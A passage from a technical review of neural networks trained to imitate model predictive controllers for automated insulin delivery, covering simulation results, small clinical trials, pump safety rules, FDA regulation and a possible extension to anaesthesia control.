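The averages can also hide a single day with much more hypoglycaemia than the others. In the cohort, the best network's time in hypoglycaemia had a mean of 0.04% and a standard deviation of 0.41 percentage points. Those figures would result if 89 out of 90 days had no hypoglycaemia and the other had 56 minutes of it.

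### A puzzle in the patient cohort

The cohort result matters most for the claim that a network trained on one virtual patient also works for others. Chen and colleagues state that every controller faced the same sampled patients and meals, but the amounts of insulin their appendix reports for each controller are hard to reconcile with that statement.

| Controller | Insulin, fixed patient (mU/min) | Insulin, cohort (mU/min) | Lowest glucose, fixed / cohort (mg/dL) |
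|---|---|---|---|
| MPC, true state | 28.1 ± 1.0 | 20.7 ± 4.6 | 123 / 116 |
| MPC, estimated state | 28.0 ± 1.2 | 20.6 ± 6.5 | 85 / 95 |
| Network, dose chosen by reading | 29.0 ± 0.7 | 28.6 ± 0.7 | 82 / 87 |

Both MPCs gave the cohort about a quarter less insulin than they gave the fixed patient, and the amount varied widely between patients, as expected. The network gave the cohort nearly the same amount as it gave the fixed patient, with no more variation than for a single patient. This was 38% more insulin than the MPC with the true state gave the cohort.

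In the cohort, the network gave 38% more insulin than the true-state MPC, which should have caused a lot of hypoglycaemia, but its lowest glucose was only 29 mg/dL lower. For the fixed patient, it gave only 3% more insulin and its lowest glucose was 41 mg/dL lower. The other two versions of the network show the same pattern. The networks' cohort runs may have used patients much closer to the training patient than the ones the MPCs treated, or the table may contain an error. The 47 doses spread significantly further apart in the cohort than for the fixed patient, so the network's inputs must have changed somehow, which is evidence against the first explanation. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the figure of 85.57% is weak evidence that the network generalises to other patients.

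One controller also may not suit everyone in practice. Stony Brook University's *A Smart Artificial Pancreas for Patients with Diabetes*, a 2020 grant proposal, cites data from real patients showing that a single algorithm with a few adjusted parameters is not effective and can harm some patients. It proposes imitation learning as one part of a more personal controller, alongside better sensing of activity and online adaptation to each patient.

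### Meals announced two and a half hours ahead

Chen and colleagues also tested the best network with meals it hadn't trained on. They made snacks larger and more likely and moved every meal two hours later, but time in range hardly changed.

| Measure | Fixed patient | Varying patient | Patient cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
| In range, training meals | 91.73% | 91.73% | 85.57% |
| In range, new meals | 91.41% | 90.77% | 85.92% |
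| Hypoglycaemia, training meals | 0.13% | 0.05% | 0.04% |
| Hypoglycaemia, new meals | 0.35% | 0.67% | 0.00% |

The extra snacks raised the average day's carbohydrate by only 15%, from 225 to 259 grams, while breakfast, lunch and dinner stayed the same size. The fixed and varying patients' lowest glucose still fell by about 6 mg/dL, and the varying patient spent more time in hypoglycaemia. Both changes are statistically significant, according to the appendix. They are small (0.67% of a day is about ten minutes), but low glucose is dangerous.

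The bigger limitation is that every controller received the exact carbohydrate content of each meal 150 minutes before the patient ate it. This let them dose early enough for the insulin to peak as the glucose arrived. It removes much of the difficulty that keeps real systems hybrid, and it helps explain how the teacher kept glucose in range almost all day. People rarely know what they will eat two and a half hours ahead, and their carbohydrate estimates are often wrong. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues add that fat and protein also change the size and timing of the rise in glucose.

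Chen and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and point to MPC designs that need less information. MathWorks' *Data-Driven Robust Control of Insulin Therapy* (2019) describes an earlier Stony Brook design that estimates meals and exercise from glucose readings. It kept virtual patients in a healthy range more than 93% of the time, with meal patterns learned from a survey of over 8,600 people. The tests differ too much to rank it against the network, but it shows that a controller can do well in simulation without advance information about meals.

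It would be dangerous to remove the announcements from the network's input but leave them in the teacher's. Each snack in the training data occurs on half of all days, and a teacher that knows about the snack gives extra insulin beforehand only on those days. A network that can't tell the days apart would learn to give about half the extra dose every day, and all of that would be an overdose on a day without the snack. To avoid this, the teacher would have to plan with the same uncertain meal information as the network, which would make its labels more cautious and put its time in range well below 99.84%.

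## From simulated patients to real drug delivery

Chen and colleagues' insulin network was tested only on simulated patients. DAgger runs the learner while it is still half-trained, which would be too dangerous on people, so that part of the training has to stay in the simulator. Training there can correct whatever drift the simulator reproduces, but not plant mismatch, because a simulated patient differs from the model only in ways the designer thought of.

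### Labels without experiments on patients

Engineers can still collect some data from people by recording an established controller at work, or by running a new network silently beside it and comparing the doses. Neither method reveals drift, because the new network's errors never affect the patient's glucose. Once a network is safe enough for a supervised trial, the MPC can label the recorded states afterwards without any risk to the participants. This amounts to a very slow DAgger, with one round per trial. But a network that is fit for a trial should rarely reach the states where corrections would be most useful.

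Labelling recorded states requires a teacher that works from measurements. Chen and colleagues' MPC can't label them because it needs the true state of the body. The University of Virginia's MPC uses an estimated state, so engineers can run it on a patient or on a patient's records.

This difference also makes the network easier to evaluate. If the MPC teacher can treat people, a clinical trial can establish how well it works, and engineers can separately check whether the network gives the same doses. Errors in the simulator then affect which states the training data cover, but each label is still the dose the MPC would give for those inputs.

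### When the patient differs from the model

A perfect copy of an MPC would repeat the mistakes the MPC makes when its model or its sensor is wrong. Suppose the model assumes that one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL. At 200 mg/dL, with a target of 120, the MPC gives two units. If exercise has made the patient more sensitive, so that each unit lowers glucose by 60, two units bring it down to 80. A faulty sensor can do similar harm even when the model is right. If it reads 200 when glucose is really 150, the same two units bring the patient to 70.

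When a meal is unannounced, the controller at first makes the opposite error and gives too little insulin. Isaacs (2026) notes in *Diabetes Dialogue* that current systems rely on users to announce meals and exercise. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* reports that users often don't announce meals.

Detecting meals from glucose readings is possible but slow. *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation* (Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) tested a detector on people. It found 83.3% of meals, after an average of 25.9 minutes. About one in six of its detections was false, and a meal-sized dose given when no one has eaten is an overdose. Insulin also acts slowly, so a dose given on detection would peak roughly 85 to 145 minutes after the meal.

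An MPC is not necessarily the best teacher for this. *The CRUMB study* compared two commercial systems in 20 children and teenagers after unannounced breakfasts. One system uses MPC, and the other uses a PID controller, a simpler method that responds to the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. Glucose peaked lower with the PID system, but the two products differ in other ways too, so the algorithm may not be the reason.

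### How the Virginia network was trained

The University of Virginia's MPC sets an insulin rate every five minutes. Castillo, Pryor and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for on-chip Model Predictive Control*, give its cost as

$$\sum_{k=0}^{N_c-1}\Big[Q(\text{IOB})\,(y_k-r_k)^2+\kappa\,\eta_k^2+\lambda\,u_k^2\Big].$$

Here $y_k$ is predicted glucose relative to 120 mg/dL, $r_k$ is a reference path that leads to this target, and $u_k$ is the insulin rate relative to the patient's normal background rate. $\eta_k$ measures how far predicted glucose falls below 70 mg/dL and makes that lower limit a soft constraint. IOB (insulin on board) is the insulin still active in the body. The weight $\lambda$ gets smaller when glucose is rising fast, which allows larger doses.

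A Kalman filter uses recent glucose readings and insulin doses to estimate the patient's state and any unexplained disturbance to glucose, such as the effect of an unannounced meal. If glucose is rising, the MPC computes its predictions with this disturbance continuing. The network receives the same inputs as the MPC: five state variables, the estimated disturbance, the rate of change of glucose, and the insulin on board.

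To generate labels, Castillo and colleagues ran the MPC on 100 virtual patients for a total of 4.5 million simulated days. They varied the size, timing and absorption of meals, physical activity, insulin sensitivity and the type of insulin. The MPC, never the learner, chose the automated doses, so this was behaviour cloning with very varied disturbances.

The runs produced about 1.3 billion state–action pairs, most of them near-duplicates from ordinary conditions. Castillo and colleagues filtered them with a distance that counts differences in both the state $x$ and the dose $u$:

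$$J_{ij}=(x_i-x_j)^\top S_x(x_i-x_j)+S_u(u_i-u_j)^2 .$$

The filter goes through the pairs one at a time and keeps a pair only if its distance from every pair already kept exceeds a threshold $J^*$. For example, with a single state variable and $S_x=1$, $S_u=0.01$ and $J^*=0.25$, two pairs whose states differ by 0.3 have a distance of 0.09 if their doses are equal, so the filter drops the second. If the doses differ by 5, the distance is 0.34 and the filter keeps both. The dataset therefore becomes denser where the MPC's response changes sharply.

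With $J^*=0.25$, raising $S_u$ from 0 to 0.01 increased the dataset from 53 million to 83 million pairs. The largest difference in correct dose between a state and its nearest neighbour in the dataset fell from 315 to 3.3, on a scale where the MPC's limit is 1,000. Overall, training on filtered data instead of raw data made the network about four times as accurate. Izquierdo Gómez and colleagues gave common states more weight for their power converter, which is roughly the opposite approach. For insulin, the rare states include the dangerous ones, so spreading the data evenly seems better.

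Cloning failed badly in Chen and colleagues' simulation, but the Virginia network's task was probably easier. The network received the same inputs as its teacher, so it didn't have to infer hidden information. Its training data also came from many patients with varied and often badly timed meals, so it would have covered a much wider range of glucose levels than data from one well-controlled patient with advance notice of every meal.

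Castillo and colleagues argue that the dataset is nearly complete because the filter rejected most states from the last simulations. At $J^*=0.25$ it rejected 87%, so about one state in eight was still new. The MPC controlled all of these simulations, so the rejection rate can't rule out gaps among states that only the network would reach. They also recommend testing on a set that is denser where the MPC is sensitive, but they built their own test set with $S_u=0$, which does not add density there.

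### Fifteen people in a hotel

Kovatchev and colleagues tested the network on people in *Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas* (2024), a randomised crossover trial in which each participant used both the network and the MPC it copied, in random order. According to the University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024), 15 adults with type 1 diabetes stayed at a hotel for back-to-back 20-hour sessions and followed their daily routines as closely as they could. (ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Neural Net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)* lists a planned 18 hours with the network.) The trial was open-label, so participants and staff knew which algorithm was in use.

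Glucose was in range 86% of the time with the network and 87% with the MPC. Over 20 hours, the one-point difference is 12 minutes. The network used about a sixth as much computation as the MPC.

The choice of comparison makes this trial a good test of copying. The network made around 240 consecutive decisions per session, so its errors could affect its later inputs, and the same people served as their own controls. The trial is much weaker evidence about rare harm because it is so small. Even if none of the 15 sessions with the network had included a serious event, the true rate could have been as high as 18% per session, at 95% confidence.

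Kovatchev told Consultant360 that the network did not learn during the trial. The team wanted to see whether a network could handle the task at all, and left adaptation to individual patients for later.

Castillo and colleagues later measured a larger speed-up, with the MPC taking 180 times as long to compute as a network with 12 small blocks of layers. The network takes up 41 kB and needs about 1 kB of working memory, whereas a typical solver would need at least 110 kB. Speed and low memory use matter in an insulin pump, where the algorithm shares a battery and a small chip with the pump's other functions.

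### Smaller networks and longer trials

The Virginia group's later system, AIDANET, can run in fully closed loop, without meal announcements. *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (Pryor et al., 2025) tested a miniature version on six adults, who spent about 36 hours in a hotel and then used the system at home with remote monitoring. A larger study, *AI-Based Fully Closed Loop (FCL) Achieves Improved Glycemia vs. Hybrid Closed Loop*, included 34 people, 12 of them aged 14 to 17.

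| Study | Time with the network | Comparison | Result, network / comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kovatchev and colleagues, 15 people | About 20 hours in a hotel | The MPC it copied | 86% / 87% in range |
| Pryor and colleagues, 6 people | A week, mostly at home | Usual care | 66.4% / 63.3% in range |
| Larger AIDANET study, 34 people | 5 days in a hotel, 7 at home | Usual care | Mean glucose 163.8 / 177.9 mg/dL |

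The lower percentages in the second study are not evidence that the smaller network copied its teacher badly, because the study had no MPC arm and the same six people managed only 63.3% with their usual treatment. Time below 70 mg/dL was 1.6% with the network and 0.9% with usual care, and no serious adverse events occurred. With six participants, none of these differences is reliable. In the larger study, mean glucose fell significantly even though participants stopped taking mealtime doses, and time below range was non-inferior. Some of that benefit may come from the MPC's design rather than the copying.

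A retrospective comparison tests the copy more directly. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* reports that the miniature network needs 11 Kb of storage, compared with about 3,500 Kb for the previous version, and that 99% of its doses were within 31.7 mU of the original algorithm's. For a patient whose glucose falls by 40 mg/dL per unit of insulin, a 31.7 mU difference would change glucose by about 1.3 mg/dL. An hour of such errors in the same direction would add up to about 15 mg/dL. At one dose every five minutes, the remaining 1% is about three doses a day, and the 99% figure puts no limit on their error. The two algorithms' doses did not differ at readings below 70 mg/dL, presumably because both stop insulin there.

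Longer trials are under way. One compares AIDANET at home in fully closed-loop, hybrid and mixed modes, with a listed start of September 2025 and an expected end of July 2026 (Syfrah, 2025). Another, *Effectiveness of Artificial-Intelligence (AI) Bolus Priming*, is intended to add AI-generated meal doses for 50 participants and to finish in April 2027. The benefit of anticipating meals is hard to predict. In a trial of 35 adults that Al-Dhaleai and colleagues describe, anticipating meals did not significantly improve time in range after meals compared with fully closed-loop control alone.

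### Limits around the dosing algorithm

Insulin acts so slowly that a controller can correct the same high reading several times. Our example patient needs two units at 200 mg/dL. A controller that gave two units at every reading would deliver 24 in the first hour, when glucose had barely begun to fall. Dosing algorithms therefore track active insulin and either subtract it from the dose or dose more cautiously.

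In the Virginia MPC, the weight $Q(\text{IOB})$ shrinks as active insulin builds up, so the controller responds less to high glucose. This lets it respond strongly at the start of a meal without giving too much insulin later. Because this adjustment is part of the MPC's cost function, the network must learn it from the labels and reproduces it only approximately. A separate rule that caps the dose would apply exactly, regardless of the network's output.

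Suspending insulin delivery at low glucose is a separate rule of this kind. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s *Product Classification* includes a type of controller that only suspends and resumes insulin delivery at specified glucose thresholds. Predictive versions act before glucose reaches the threshold, and the FDA (2026) cleared one from Medtronic in February.

Suspension depends on the sensor's accuracy. If the sensor read 50 mg/dL too high, a pump set to stop at 70 would keep delivering insulin until true glucose had fallen to 20.

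If readings stop, the pump can return to a preset rate. According to the FDA's clearance text for the Omnipod 5 pump, reproduced by Innolitics, the user receives no more than the preprogrammed background rate after 20 minutes without sensor data, until valid readings return. This limits the harm the controller can do without readings, but even the normal rate may be too much if glucose was already low when the signal failed. The clearance text also describes an activity mode that users can switch on before exercise, which reduces insulin and raises the glucose target to 150 mg/dL.

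These rules work like a simple safety filter, without the plant model that a predictive filter needs. They also change the states the network encounters, so the simulator should include them during training. The state estimator has to receive the dose the pump actually delivered. Otherwise it would overestimate active insulin after every suspension and give the network incorrect inputs.

### Clearance and updates

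In the United States, a dosing algorithm counts as a medical device in its own right. The FDA (2022) defines an interoperable automated glycemic controller as a device that automatically calculates drug doses from inputs such as glucose. These controllers belong to class II, the middle of three risk classes, and must meet special controls specific to this type of device as well as the general rules. The FDA classified them this way in December 2019, when it authorised Control-IQ, a system that grew out of earlier Virginia research. Later products can use the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

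The definition describes what the device does, so it covers a network as well as the MPC it copies. Meeting the special controls does not eliminate risk. Health Data Management's *FDA clears interoperable automated glycemic controller* quotes the agency's warning that doses can still be wrong or delayed, and that lost communication or cyberattacks can cause faults. The Virginia networks have not reached this stage, though two received an investigational device exemption, which permits clinical testing but not sale.

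A manufacturer that wants to retrain a network after clearance can submit a predetermined change control plan along with its application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the agency's final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices. A plan has three parts, as Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, summarises:

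1. a description of the planned modifications
2. the methods for developing, validating and implementing them
3. an assessment of their impact

If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the covered changes without a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Other changes may still need one.

Copying an MPC should suit this arrangement. A plan could keep the teacher fixed, specify how the manufacturer will retrain the network, and limit how far the network's doses may differ from the teacher's on an agreed set of states. A network that keeps learning from each patient would be harder to cover, because it would no longer have a fixed teacher to be compared with, and tests of last month's weights are weak evidence about today's. That will matter for the Virginia group, which plans to deploy adaptive, personalised systems within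 a couple of years, according to UVA Health. *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery* argues that safety logic must remain auditable to satisfy regulators, which is another reason to keep suspension and dose limits outside the network.

### Propofol and the depth of anaesthesia

General anaesthesia poses a similar control problem over a few hours instead of a lifetime. Propofol makes the patient unconscious and remifentanil relieves pain. A monitor converts the brain's electrical activity into the Bispectral Index (BIS), which runs from 100 for a fully awake patient to 0 for no brain activity. The usual target range is 40 to 60.

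Raymond, Moussa and colleagues (2025), in *MPC for tracking for anesthesia dynamics*, describe the standard patient model. For each drug it tracks the concentration in the blood, the muscles, the fat and the brain. Muscle and fat respond about 10 and 100 times more slowly than blood and brain. If $c_p$ and $c_r$ are the concentrations of propofol and remifentanil in the brain, and $C_p$ and $C_r$ are the concentrations at which each drug alone has half its full effect, then

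$$\text{BIS}=E_0-E_{\max}\frac{U^\gamma}{1+U^\gamma},\qquad U=\frac{c_p}{C_p}+\frac{c_r}{C_r}.$$

$E_0$ is the patient's BIS without drugs, $E_{\max}$ is the largest possible reduction, and $\gamma$ sets how steep the response is. With $E_0=E_{\max}=100$ and $\gamma=2$, a BIS of 50 requires $U=1$. If $U$ is 20% too high, the BIS drops to 41, and if it is 20% too low, the BIS rises to 61, which is outside the range.

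Many combinations of the two drugs give the same $U$, so an MPC may have several good answers for one state. Averaging them is much less harmful here than it was for the robot facing an obstacle. For example, the pairs (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) both add to 1, and so does their average, (0.7, 0.3). A network that averaged such labels would still target the right depth of unconsciousness, though perhaps not with the mix of drugs the anaesthetist preferred.

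Pawlowski et al. used MPC on four patients during elective plastic surgery and found it feasible, so a controller that a network could be trained to copy already exists. But nobody appears to have published a network trained to copy an anaesthesia MPC. Raymond and colleagues made their MPC resemble an anaesthetist by designing its cost function, not by training on examples, so *MPC-based Anesthesiologists Imitating Control of Propofol and Remifentanil during Anesthesia Maintenance* (2025) is not an exception, despite its title.

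Most learned controllers for anaesthesia use reinforcement learning without an MPC teacher. Schamberg, Badgeley and Brown (2020), in *Controlling Level of Unconsciousness by Titrating Propofol with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network on simulated patients with randomised parameters. Its median error was 1.7%, compared with 3.4% for a PID controller. *Towards Real-World Applications of Personalized Anesthesia Using Policy Constraint Q Learning* (2023) uses a method that keeps the learned policy close to the decisions in its data. This is closer to imitation learning, but it imitates clinicians rather than an MPC controller. More recent work extends reinforcement learning to sedation in intensive care and to several drugs at once, as in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Anesthetics Collaborative Control* (2025).

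### What carries over from insulin

Much of the Virginia method would transfer to anaesthesia. Engineers could run an MPC on many varied virtual patients, filter the data, train a network on it, put fixed limits on the network's doses, and then compare it with the MPC in the same kind of trial. An anaesthetic pump can't remove a drug it has already delivered either. After a long operation, muscle and fat return stored drug to the blood, so an overdose can continue after the infusion stops.

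The teacher would first need a realistic state estimator. Raymond and colleagues assume that the controller can measure the drug concentrations in every compartment without noise, and they tested the controller on a single simulated patient. A network trained on that controller's labels but given only the BIS would lack information the controller used, the same problem Chen and colleagues' network had. The virtual patients would also need realistic disturbances, with surgical stimulation in place of meals.

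Supervision is much easier in an operating theatre, because an anaesthetist is present throughout and can take over. This makes it safer to test a fully trained network and record the states it reaches, but it is still unacceptable to let a partly trained network choose the doses.

There is less reason to copy an MPC into a network for anaesthesia, however, because the controller can run on a full-sized computer with mains power, while an insulin pump has to run for days on a small battery. For a linear MPC like Raymond and colleagues', an ordinary solver is probably fast enough. A network would be more useful if the MPC had to plan for many plausible patients at once.
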